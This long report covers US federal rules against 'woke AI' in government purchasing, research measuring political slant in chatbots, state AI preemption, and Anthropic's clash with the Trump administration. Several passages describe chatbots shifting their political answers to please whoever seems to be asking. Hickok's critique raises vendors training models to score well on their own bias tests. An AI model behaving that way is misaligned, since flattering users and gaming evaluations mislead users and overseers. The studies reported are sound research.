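Vought left much to common sense. He noted that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cyberattacks for a security team. The rules don't apply to national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to follow them there where practical. Agencies also don't have to apply them to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Vought also excluded the government's development of general methods for testing AI, including red-teaming, so the memo did not affect CAISI's work on frontier models.

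Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. New solicitations had to include the requirements immediately. Agencies were to add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend. The memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless the budget office decides otherwise, while the executive order has no expiry date.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) called the memo the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest buyer and its demands can affect how companies build their products. The firm also considered the memo relatively limited because it bans no particular model and many developers already publish some of the documents it requires.

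Vought told agencies to make relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which increases the legal risk for vendors. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to its payment can owe three times the government's losses, and a whistleblower can bring the case. A company that promised neutrality and hid test results showing the opposite might therefore owe damages as well as lose its contract.

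### What a vendor gives the Energy Department

On 8 May 2026, two months after the deadline, the Energy Department told its contracting officers how to apply the memo. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a ready-made contract clause.

Before the department asks for offers, the office that wants the chatbot must assess its likely effects, including on civil rights, privacy and cybersecurity. If the chatbot will be a principal basis for deciding who gets a grant, it counts as "high-impact", and the department's chief AI officer and lawyers must review it. Bidders must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias.

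The contractor must supply its acceptable use policy, an account of what the model can and can't do, a description of how it handles data, and guidance for users. It must give users a way to report biased, harmful or false answers. It must also notify the department before making any material change to the model's design, training data, safety policies or content moderation that would probably affect the model's accuracy, neutrality or safety.

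The testing is more demanding. The company must look for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using prompt pairs where feasible. The tester asks the model for the same thing twice and changes only the political side, for example the best case for a Republican tax plan and then for a Democratic one. The tester then compares the length, tone and accuracy of the answers over many such pairs. Lukianoff's staff tried a less systematic version of this with their poems. The company must check its compliance every year and, on request, describe its system prompts and pre-release red-teaming.

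If the department finds a material failure, it notifies the company in writing and sets a deadline for correcting the problem at the company's expense. After that it may withhold payment, suspend some of the chatbot's functions, record the failure in the company's performance file or end the contract. Neither this clause nor Vought's memo mentions the decommissioning costs that Trump told agencies to write into every contract.

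In one respect the department's clause is stricter than the order. Trump prohibited developers from intentionally building in undisclosed judgments. The Energy Department also requires that a model's default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the developer intended. Read literally, this conflicts with truth-seeking, because an accurate answer about measles vaccination disadvantages the viewpoint that it is useless. A sensible official would choose accuracy, but the clause doesn't require this. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, had raised the measles example with Michigan Public on the day Trump signed the order, when he asked what counts as political.

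The letter also keeps some of what Trump's order seems to condemn. It defines algorithmic bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness, and says the term matters because the government must serve all citizens "equitably". It tells vendors to follow NIST's risk framework, which still included its passages on diversity. The department may simply have reused older text. Either way, its officials added tests of political bias and kept the existing tests of demographic bias.

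The rules do not yet cover the contracts under which companies and universities run the national laboratories. This is a large exclusion because the laboratories do much of the government's scientific work on nuclear weapons. The department said that applying the rules to research was too complex and promised further guidance.

### The purchasing agency and the Pentagon choose different wording

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, had more trouble with the clause it proposed in June 2026. It received more than 75 comments, many of them hostile. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large federal contracts, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir's platform runs other companies' models, and the company called it irrational to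 hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia, the chip maker, worried instead that the obligations could fall on whoever published an open model, even a publisher that had never dealt with the government and had no means of complying. A coalition of contractors wrote that its members could not generally "guarantee model neutrality" in somebody else's product.

GSA softened much of this. Its revised clause, mandatory for new contracts from 19 October, dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of the text. It requires vendors only to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, though they must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes in an interview reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). She thought they showed how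 unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

GSA also kept the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what that phrase meant, and feared that officials might call any content they disliked ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had also objected to the draft, thought an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though he considered it much less open to political abuse than the first version.

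The Pentagon went back to Trump's wording. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause became mandatory, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent the armed services a memo saying that compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles was compulsory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the templates that came with the memo, which gave buyers standard text for enforcing the principles, adaptable to the risk of each purchase. GSA, by contrast, had mostly removed the principles from its contract language that month.

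By December 2026, no agency was widely known to have refused or ended a contract under the order. Such cases could exist, since an agency that picks a competitor's model may attract no attention. The Pentagon publicly broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models, not because it found that the models had failed the order's two principles.

### Markey's constitutional objection

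Senator Markey, the Democrat who had worked with a Republican on AI and biological attacks in 2023, wrote to the heads of leading AI companies on the day Trump signed the order. Markey (2025) called the order "patently unconstitutional" and urged them to fight it. He argued that the First Amendment forbids the government from pressuring companies to adopt political viewpoints, and that the order used money to apply that pressure. He expected a company with a contract worth millions or billions of dollars to make sure its chatbot said nothing to upset the administration, particularly since nobody had defined neutrality.

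The obvious reply, which Trump gave in the order, is that the government was choosing what to buy. A federal agency that puts a chatbot on its website is largely speaking for itself, and it may prefer one that does not lecture visitors, just as it may reject a training manual it finds slanted. The Supreme Court has given the government considerable freedom here. In 1991 it upheld a rule that stopped family-planning clinics from giving abortion counselling within a federally funded programme. But in 2013 it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition extended to their speech outside the programme.

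Requiring a benefits agency's chatbot to be neutral would resemble the 1991 case. Refusing to buy a government version of Gemini unless Google also changed the public one would be more like the 2013 case. The order itself is mostly on the safer side of this distinction, because it concerns the models that agencies buy. The action plan is riskier because it would limit contracts to developers who keep "their systems" free from bias, which could mean everything a company sells.

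Markey still had a good practical point. Frontier models are expensive to develop, so a company may prefer to sell the same one to the government and the public. Sahota thought that some companies might instead release separate "anti-woke" chatbots with fewer safeguards to win federal business. A court would probably want evidence that officials had used contracts to change what other customers received, which the order's terms alone don't provide.

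Markey's claims about bias are less convincing. He said Republicans were mistaking factual answers for liberal ones, which may often be true but doesn't explain Gemini's pictures. As evidence that the real problem lay elsewhere, he quoted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as writing that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, since it may repeat what people have written about it online.

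His constitutional argument closely resembles the one Missouri made against Biden's officials in *Murthy*. The parties had switched positions, as Lukianoff had told House Democrats they would.

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, provided a clearer case of government pressure on speech than the order did. In July 2025, two weeks before Trump signed it, Bailey demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots. He complained that chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to rate recent presidents on antisemitism. His office had taken part in *Murthy* on the side of free speech. Trump defended the order as a purchasing decision, but that defence would not have helped Bailey, a law-enforcement officer questioning private companies about an opinion their products had given the public.

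### Does the order impose an ideology of its own?

Camille Stewart Gloster (2025), a cybersecurity official in Biden's White House, made this charge most directly in *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm*. She argued that the administration was redefining neutrality in political terms. She considers unconscious bias a scientific finding and argued that calling it an ideology will make models less accurate. A hiring program trained on a company's past decisions can learn the company's past prejudices, and engineers who are not allowed to discuss bias will find it harder to correct them.

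She conceded that Gemini had been a design failure, but she thought nobody could repair a government ban on whole subjects the way a company can test and repair a model that has overcorrected.

That contrast depends on reading more into the order than it contains. Trump did not ban DEI or climate science from training data, and the order doesn't mention climate. The instruction on climate is in the action plan and concerns a voluntary guide to managing risk, so it would take several further steps to get from there to the worse wildfire and flood forecasts she warns about. Bias testing wasn't dropped either, and both Vought's memo and the Energy Department's clause call for more of it.

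The charge is stronger against the order's choice of targets. The principles apply to any ideology, but every idea Trump named belongs to the left. An official checking a model against them will find five concepts from the left to watch for and none from the right. Vought's removal of "such as DEI" helped, though the order itself still contains the phrase and has "woke" in its title. He may have made the change because a neutrality rule that names only one side's errors invites a lawsuit.

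Grok gave Trump an early chance to show that the rule applied to both sides. In July 2025, about two weeks before the order, the chatbot produced antisemitic tirades. According to Michigan Public, xAI blamed outdated code that included instructions to be "maximally based", slang for holding strong opinions however troubling, and not to fear offending the "politically correct". If a hidden instruction to promote diversity is an ideological judgment, these instructions surely are too. Days later the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI broke no rule, because the order did not yet exist, and the company said it had fixed the fault. But Trump's examples left out the episode, though it was far more recent than Gemini's.

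### Vendors that test themselves

Merve Hickok's Center for AI and Digital Policy had pressed for federal AI purchasing rules for years. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Hickok argued that the order's stated goal of neutral and accurate models was worthy but that the memo would not achieve it. Her main objection was that vendors supply the evidence about their own products. A company can choose tests its model already does well on, or train the model to do well on the tests, and then report the scores.

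She also complained that Vought had set no minimum level of detail for model cards. xAI first released Grok 4 without a system card. In a later card, the company admitted political bias but said little about what it had done to reduce it. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". An agency could accept such a document and still meet the memo's minimum requirements.

Other measures partly address these concerns. Vought wrote that his memo complements one from April 2025, which Hickok says requires independent evaluation of AI that agencies buy, so that requirement presumably still applies to language models. The Energy Department's letter provides for independent testing, and GSA kept the right to run its own checks. Hickok also worried that complaints about bad answers would go only to the vendor. Vought did tell agencies to set up procedures for their own staff to report violations,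 though he did not require a public record of them. These measures depend on agencies having staff who can design a good test and the time to run it.

Her criticism of how the memo treats existing contracts is harder to answer. Most leading developers already had federal contracts when it appeared, and agencies can easily use the phrase "to the extent practicable" to justify leaving those contracts unchanged. In September 2025 xAI had agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told the budget office that buying Grok violated the order, citing Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its responses questioning the number of people murdered in the Holocaust. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty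 harsh". Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had not imposed any and was still expanding its use of Grok.

### Model cards and safety documents

Safety advocates had long wanted developers to publish what they know about their models' risks, and some of what Vought requires is close to that. A model card typically describes the dangers the developer found and what it did about them. For a frontier model, this can include tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Energy Department may also ask a vendor to describe its pre-release red-teaming, and the department's clause does not limit this to political bias.

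Biden's reporting duty specifically covered dangerous abilities and applied whether or not a developer had federal customers. Vought's rules apply only to companies that sell to the government, and the documents go to contracting staff who are looking for slanted answers. A vendor could meet the minimum requirements with a model card that omits pathogens. The rules may still make it normal for companies to provide a model card with their products, including companies that would otherwise not write one.

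Disclosure could also be used against safety work. An agency that asks which outputs a model's filters block may receive a list that includes nerve agents, slurs and contested claims about race, because developers often use the same methods for all three. An official who wants the political filters removed will then have to tell the vendor, in some detail, which other filters to keep.

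## Tests of political slant in chatbots and the part played by safety training

The July 2025 order against "woke AI" is based on the premise that commercial chatbots lean left. Many critics of AI safety also claim that developers introduced this slant while making the chatbots safe. Researchers have tested chatbots for a left-leaning slant many times, though their methods measure rather different things. It is harder to test whether safety work caused the slant, because most developers keep the details of training private.

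### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a political quiz. The tester enters a statement such as "The government should regulate corporations more", accepts only a fixed set of answers, and places the result on a scale designed for people.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. On 46 policy questions from a national survey, every model they scored came out on the Democratic side. On individual issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models looked more moderate when compared with votes in Congress. Most fell between the two parties on the main left-right scale, though they were liberal on civil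 rights. How far left a model appears therefore depends partly on whom the tester compares it with.

The measured slant also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, and all six leaned left on all three. They then repeated the questions, adding a short phrase in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. When the user instead claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%. When the researchers asked the models who was probably asking these questions, the models nearly always answered that it was a researcher, pollster or academic, and they usually gave the Democratic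 answer as the one that person wanted.

So a questionnaire may partly measure a chatbot's tendency to give answers that would please a professor, as if one were asking the questions. But people who tell a chatbot nothing about their politics still get its default answers, and a model whose answers shift to match each user's politics isn't neutral either.

Fixed answers cause another problem, because a model that would normally set out both sides has to pick one. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 84 unfinished sentences to complete with no set answers. On political subjects, the finished chatbot consistently described several points of view. Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from the fixed-answer format. That can't be the whole explanation, because people have also found slant in answers that models wrote freely.

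### Paired prompts and how they are scored

Paired prompts, the method named in the Energy Department's contract clause, let a model answer in its own words. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit best known for its warnings about catastrophic risk. They asked the model to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It produced a sweeping critique of Christianity under ten headings, from the cover-up of abuse to political authoritarianism. For Islam, it first declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion", then offered five criticisms, mostly of particular laws, movements and interpretations.

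The researchers used a language model to score each pair of answers for bias and each answer for helpfulness. The model read both answers together, looked for 38 rhetorical techniques, and rated the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. It also rated each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. The researchers then averaged the ratings and expressed them as percentages. For example, if "no bias" were worth 100 points, "slight" 50 and "frequent" 0, a chatbot with one pair rated "frequent", one "slight" and two "no bias" would score 62.5%.

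The test scores both balance and helpfulness because either score can be misleading on its own. If a model hedges every answer, its paired answers will match but give little help, while a model that argues whatever the user wants will be helpful but one-sided in both directions. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for balance and 76% for helpfulness.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a simpler score, the share of prompt pairs for which a grading model finds the two answers comparable in depth, engagement and evidence. The test covered 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest (97%), followed by xAI's Grok 4 (96%), Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%).

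A percentage like this doesn't show which side got the worse answers, so Llama 4's score shows only that it often treated the two sides unequally. The method is also based on the assumption that both sides deserve equally good answers, which is doubtful on a question like measles vaccination. The graders can also be wrong. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model was grading its own answers, although in a check GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

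A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer separately for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's anger. OpenAI's models did well on calm questions and less well on angry ones, and they were least objective on the angry liberal ones. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias. That figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics, so it gives little idea of how ChatGPT handles the ones that are.

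### Ratings by Republicans and Democrats

Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans of both parties to judge the slant of the answers. In all, 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, according to the abstract of *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluation*.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant, because Democrats had no partisan reason to complain. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which raters saw as close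 to neutral on average. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived slant, despite Elon Musk's promises of unbiased output.

When a model was told to take a neutral stance, raters saw its answers as less biased and trusted them more. Hall acknowledges the method's weakness, which is that how neutral an answer looks may not reflect how accurate it is.

### Results for the models of 2026

In mid-2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions. Most leaned left, including Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

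*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the newspaper's experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and disputed its conclusion. According to the post, the newspaper found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. One objection was that scepticism about tariffs isn't left-wing, since most Republicans shared it before Trump. Any test with a fixed answer key has this problem, because the parties' positions change over time.

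The results for Grok are the most confusing. Aldahoul and colleagues found xAI's models to be the most conservative on average, though still on the Democratic side of the electorate. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that groups Grok with the left-leaning majority and another in which it was the only right-leaning model of eight. When Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test on a later version, Grok 4.3, it scored 53%, against 96% for Grok 4 six months earlier. On their own test, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average of the seven commercial models and Grok 4.3 the worst. Some of this variation may come from differences in set-up, such as the standing instructions each tester gave the model. But developers also revise their models every few months, and a yearly compliance check like the one the Energy Department requires could miss a change this large.

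### How preference training works

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The base version of Llama 3.1 that Tam studied completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege". It could imitate either party and tended to follow the opening words.

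The developer then trains the model on example conversations, and after that on preferences. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many of these choices to give each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices.

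A chatbot could pick up a political slant from the text it was trained on, the preferences of the people who rated its answers, the developer's written rules, or the examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests.

### Source text, raters and written rules

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six datasets used to train three open model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.7 to 6.3. The ratio was about 1.8 in the main body of text used to train one family, OLMo 3, and highest in the much smaller datasets used for its later training. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the documents and those of the models trained on them had an average correlation of 0.88. The base models mostly leaned the same way as the finished ones, but more weakly.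 The correlation doesn't prove that the training text caused the models' lean, but it makes the text a strong candidate.

Other researchers attribute more of the slant to later training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and finished versions of three model families. The base versions were mostly near the political centre, and the finished ones were close to strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports a similar shift in three open model families, though none of the models was extreme. The results in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) are less clear, because later training had a small or moderate effect on most questions and reversed the direction of the slant on several.

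A base model might score near the centre because it is bad at answering surveys. Aldahoul and colleagues partly ruled this out by reversing the order of the options, which changed few answers. The lean probably gets much of its direction from the source text and becomes stronger and more consistent with later training.

"Later training" covers many things, however, including good manners, honesty and refusing to help with weapons. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) examined training for truthfulness separately. Three ordinary reward models, trained on people's preferences, all gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. The raters' politics might have caused this, but so might anything else they rewarded. The researchers therefore trained new reward models only on correct and incorrect answers, using four sets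 of facts and three sizes of model, and removed the little political content they found. They tested the new models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, one from each side. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of fact set and model size.

The findings do not establish that liberal opinions are truer. Many of the statements were about values, GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, and on taxes the right-leaning ones scored higher. The researchers checked whether the models had learned quirks of wording, such as "not" appearing more often in false statements, and found that this explained little outside one of the four datasets. They did not settle on a cause. But the reward models were trained without human preference data or examples of refusal, so a left lean can arise without either.

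Written rules can have the opposite effect. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Phan and colleagues tested the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and found that they made its answers more balanced but less helpful by about the same amount. The researchers got better results from training. They used roughly 1,000 prompts to reward a small Chinese model, Qwen3-14B, for being both balanced and helpful, and its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%.

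### Does learning to refuse change a model's politics?

Refusals are too rare to account for much of what the tests have found, though a refusal can be slanted, as GPT-5.5's answers on the two religions show. Llama 4 failed about 460 of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs. It refused 9% of the 2,700 requests, or roughly 240, so even if each refusal had made a different pair fail, refusals would explain only about half of its failures. The other models refused less often. OpenAI also found that its models rarely refused political questions.

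Refusal training might still change the answers a model does give. The closest evidence comes from *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which compares 26 models on questions about culture. Models with more of the later training refused sensitive questions more often, but the answers they gave were no less accurate. If the same is true of political questions, refusal training mostly withholds some answers without changing the others, and a political lean in the answers a model gives would need another cause.

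Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) that any system trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because inclusivity, fairness, respect for evidence and avoiding harm are progressive principles. He doesn't regard this as a fault, but his argument supports critics who say that safety training makes chatbots left-leaning. The argument is too strong, because many conservatives would claim fairness and honesty as their own, and Gemini's results suggest that a developer can train a model heavily and still get balanced answers. It also depends on a definition of harm broad enough to include insults as well as weapons.

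The claim that chatbots leaned left is therefore mostly right about their default answers, and raters from both parties agreed. But it is wrong about some models and exaggerates how fixed the lean is. The lean may also have little effect on users. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, conversations with a model changed people's opinions when the researchers had told it to argue for one side, but had no detectable effect otherwise.

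The claim that safety work caused the lean has much less support. Later training as a whole probably strengthened the lean, and rules against offensive content may have contributed. But none of these studies isolates the effect of training a model to refuse help with weapons or cyberattacks. A researcher could do that by training only one of two copies of the same model to refuse such requests, then giving both the same paired political prompts, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

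## October 2025 to summer 2026: state AI laws and the dispute with Anthropic

On 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued his memo on unbiased models, Trump also signed Executive Order 14365, which was aimed at state AI laws. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July against a ten-year moratorium on those laws, and a second attempt in Congress to block them had failed late in the year. A draft of the order leaked in November, and the White House then seemed to pause it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

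### Colorado's law and "false results"

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, Trump argued that fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate business beyond their borders. He also wrote that state laws increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias within models". His only example of this was Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently or having a different impact on them.

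Suppose a lender's model accurately predicts who will repay a loan, and 80 of every 100 applicants from one group score high enough to qualify, compared with 70 of every 100 from another. If the law required the lender to approve both groups at the same rate, one way to comply would be to raise some people's scores above what the evidence supports. A raised score would be a false result in a fairly ordinary sense of the phrase.

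Colorado's law didn't go that far. It defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and Trump left out the word "unlawful". It required companies to take reasonable care but didn't require them to equalise outcomes. It covered decisions about things like jobs and loans, not what a chatbot tells a user about history. A lender can change its cut-off or drop a doubtful variable without falsifying any prediction. Sometimes a disparity exists because the model is wrong, and correcting it makes the results more accurate. The conflict Trump described can arise under a strict rule on impact, but his argument relies heavily on the word "may".

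A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The Attorney General had to set up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law that requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

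### How the order could reach SB 53

Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models and exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, according to Amodei's *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). It does not regulate what models say about race or sex, and a company can comply without changing its model's answers.

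Trump didn't name SB 53, but several of his instructions could apply to it. Commerce's list had to include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The task force could challenge any state law at odds with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Trump promised that his proposals to Congress would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but he made no such promise about laws on catastrophic risk.

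SB 53's defeat was not certain. Courts often let governments require factual disclosures from businesses, and a federal standard might have turned out much like California's. But the order's only example of ideological bias was a discrimination law, while its remedies extended to SB 53, a law about mass casualties, so a reader who knew only the example would not have guessed that SB 53 was at risk.

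### The March 2026 framework and Hageman's bill

The order called for a legislative proposal, and the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in March. It asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. Such a ban would affect SB 53 more directly than Colorado's law, much of which covers employers and lenders that use AI. The framework does not mention Colorado or algorithmic discrimination.

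Trump's advisers also wanted to stop states penalising developers when other people used their models unlawfully, for example if a terrorist used one to make a weapon. They opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI. On frontier models, they asked only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what the models could do and plan for "potential concerns", partly by consulting developers. States would therefore lose the power to regulate frontier development without any federal regulator gaining it.

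A separate part of the framework, on censorship, recommends that Congress stop the government from coercing AI providers into changing content for "partisan or ideological agendas" and give Americans a way to seek redress.

Hageman turned that part into a bill, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, which she introduced on 11 June 2026. Any American citizen injured by a federal employee's conduct could sue that employee. The forbidden conduct is described in the Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). An employee could not coerce, induce or even "encourage" an AI provider to:

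- suppress or alter a model's answers because of their viewpoint
- change training data or a model's weights to filter out a viewpoint
- give someone worse access because of their politics
- collect or disclose a user's prompts in order to monitor or punish lawful expression

Hageman's bill separates speech from weapons better than her arguments had. Earlier in the year, she had counted pre-deployment testing as part of the censorship programme. The bill leaves most of that testing alone, because an official who urges a developer to make its model refuse nerve agent recipes, for example, isn't acting against a viewpoint.

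The bill could, however, create legal problems for Trump's order on "woke AI", which she cited in support of the bill. An Energy Department official who tells a vendor that its chatbot favours DEI and asks for a change is encouraging a provider to alter answers because of their viewpoint. The official would reply that the change restores neutrality, and a court would have to decide what counts as neutral. The bill also wouldn't remove the main obstacle in *Murthy*, since a plaintiff must still show that a particular official's conduct caused the injury.

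### Sacks accuses Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks as holding Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". The order Trump signed in December gave Sacks's office a consulting role in choosing which state laws to challenge.

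Cruz and Vance had made the same argument about incumbents, but this time the target was a single developer. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, wrote that effective altruists and the "AI safety lobby" had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

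Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei answered the charges at length a week later. On start-ups, he pointed to SB 53's revenue exemption and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. On state laws, he said he preferred a single federal standard but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. On bias, he cited the Stanford survey of Republican and Democratic raters and a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less politically biased than most major rivals.

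Amodei's reply about start-ups is strong, because a law that exempts small companies is unlikely to crush them. Anthropic was also the only major AI developer to support SB 53, so the law does not look like an industry-wide scheme. Regulatory capture could still happen more subtly, if a company proposes rules that match what it already does and leaves its rivals to make most of the changes. The published tests for bias support his narrower claim that nobody had reason to single out Claude.

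None of this answered Krishnan's point about political allies, and Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", which gave his critics something to use against him. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and said it had portrayed itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". In his statement, Amodei listed Anthropic's federal contracts, praised Trump's AI plan and quoted Vance approvingly at the beginning and end. On 4 December he met administration officials and senators of both parties in Washington to repair relations, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*.

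### Two limits on military use

That same day, Anthropic's leaders were also negotiating with the Pentagon. The best account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side disputed.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use allowed some things the public's did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while those terms were in force. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

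Amodei thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. On autonomous weapons, he said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could be so grave, which is close to an ordinary engineering judgement about safety.

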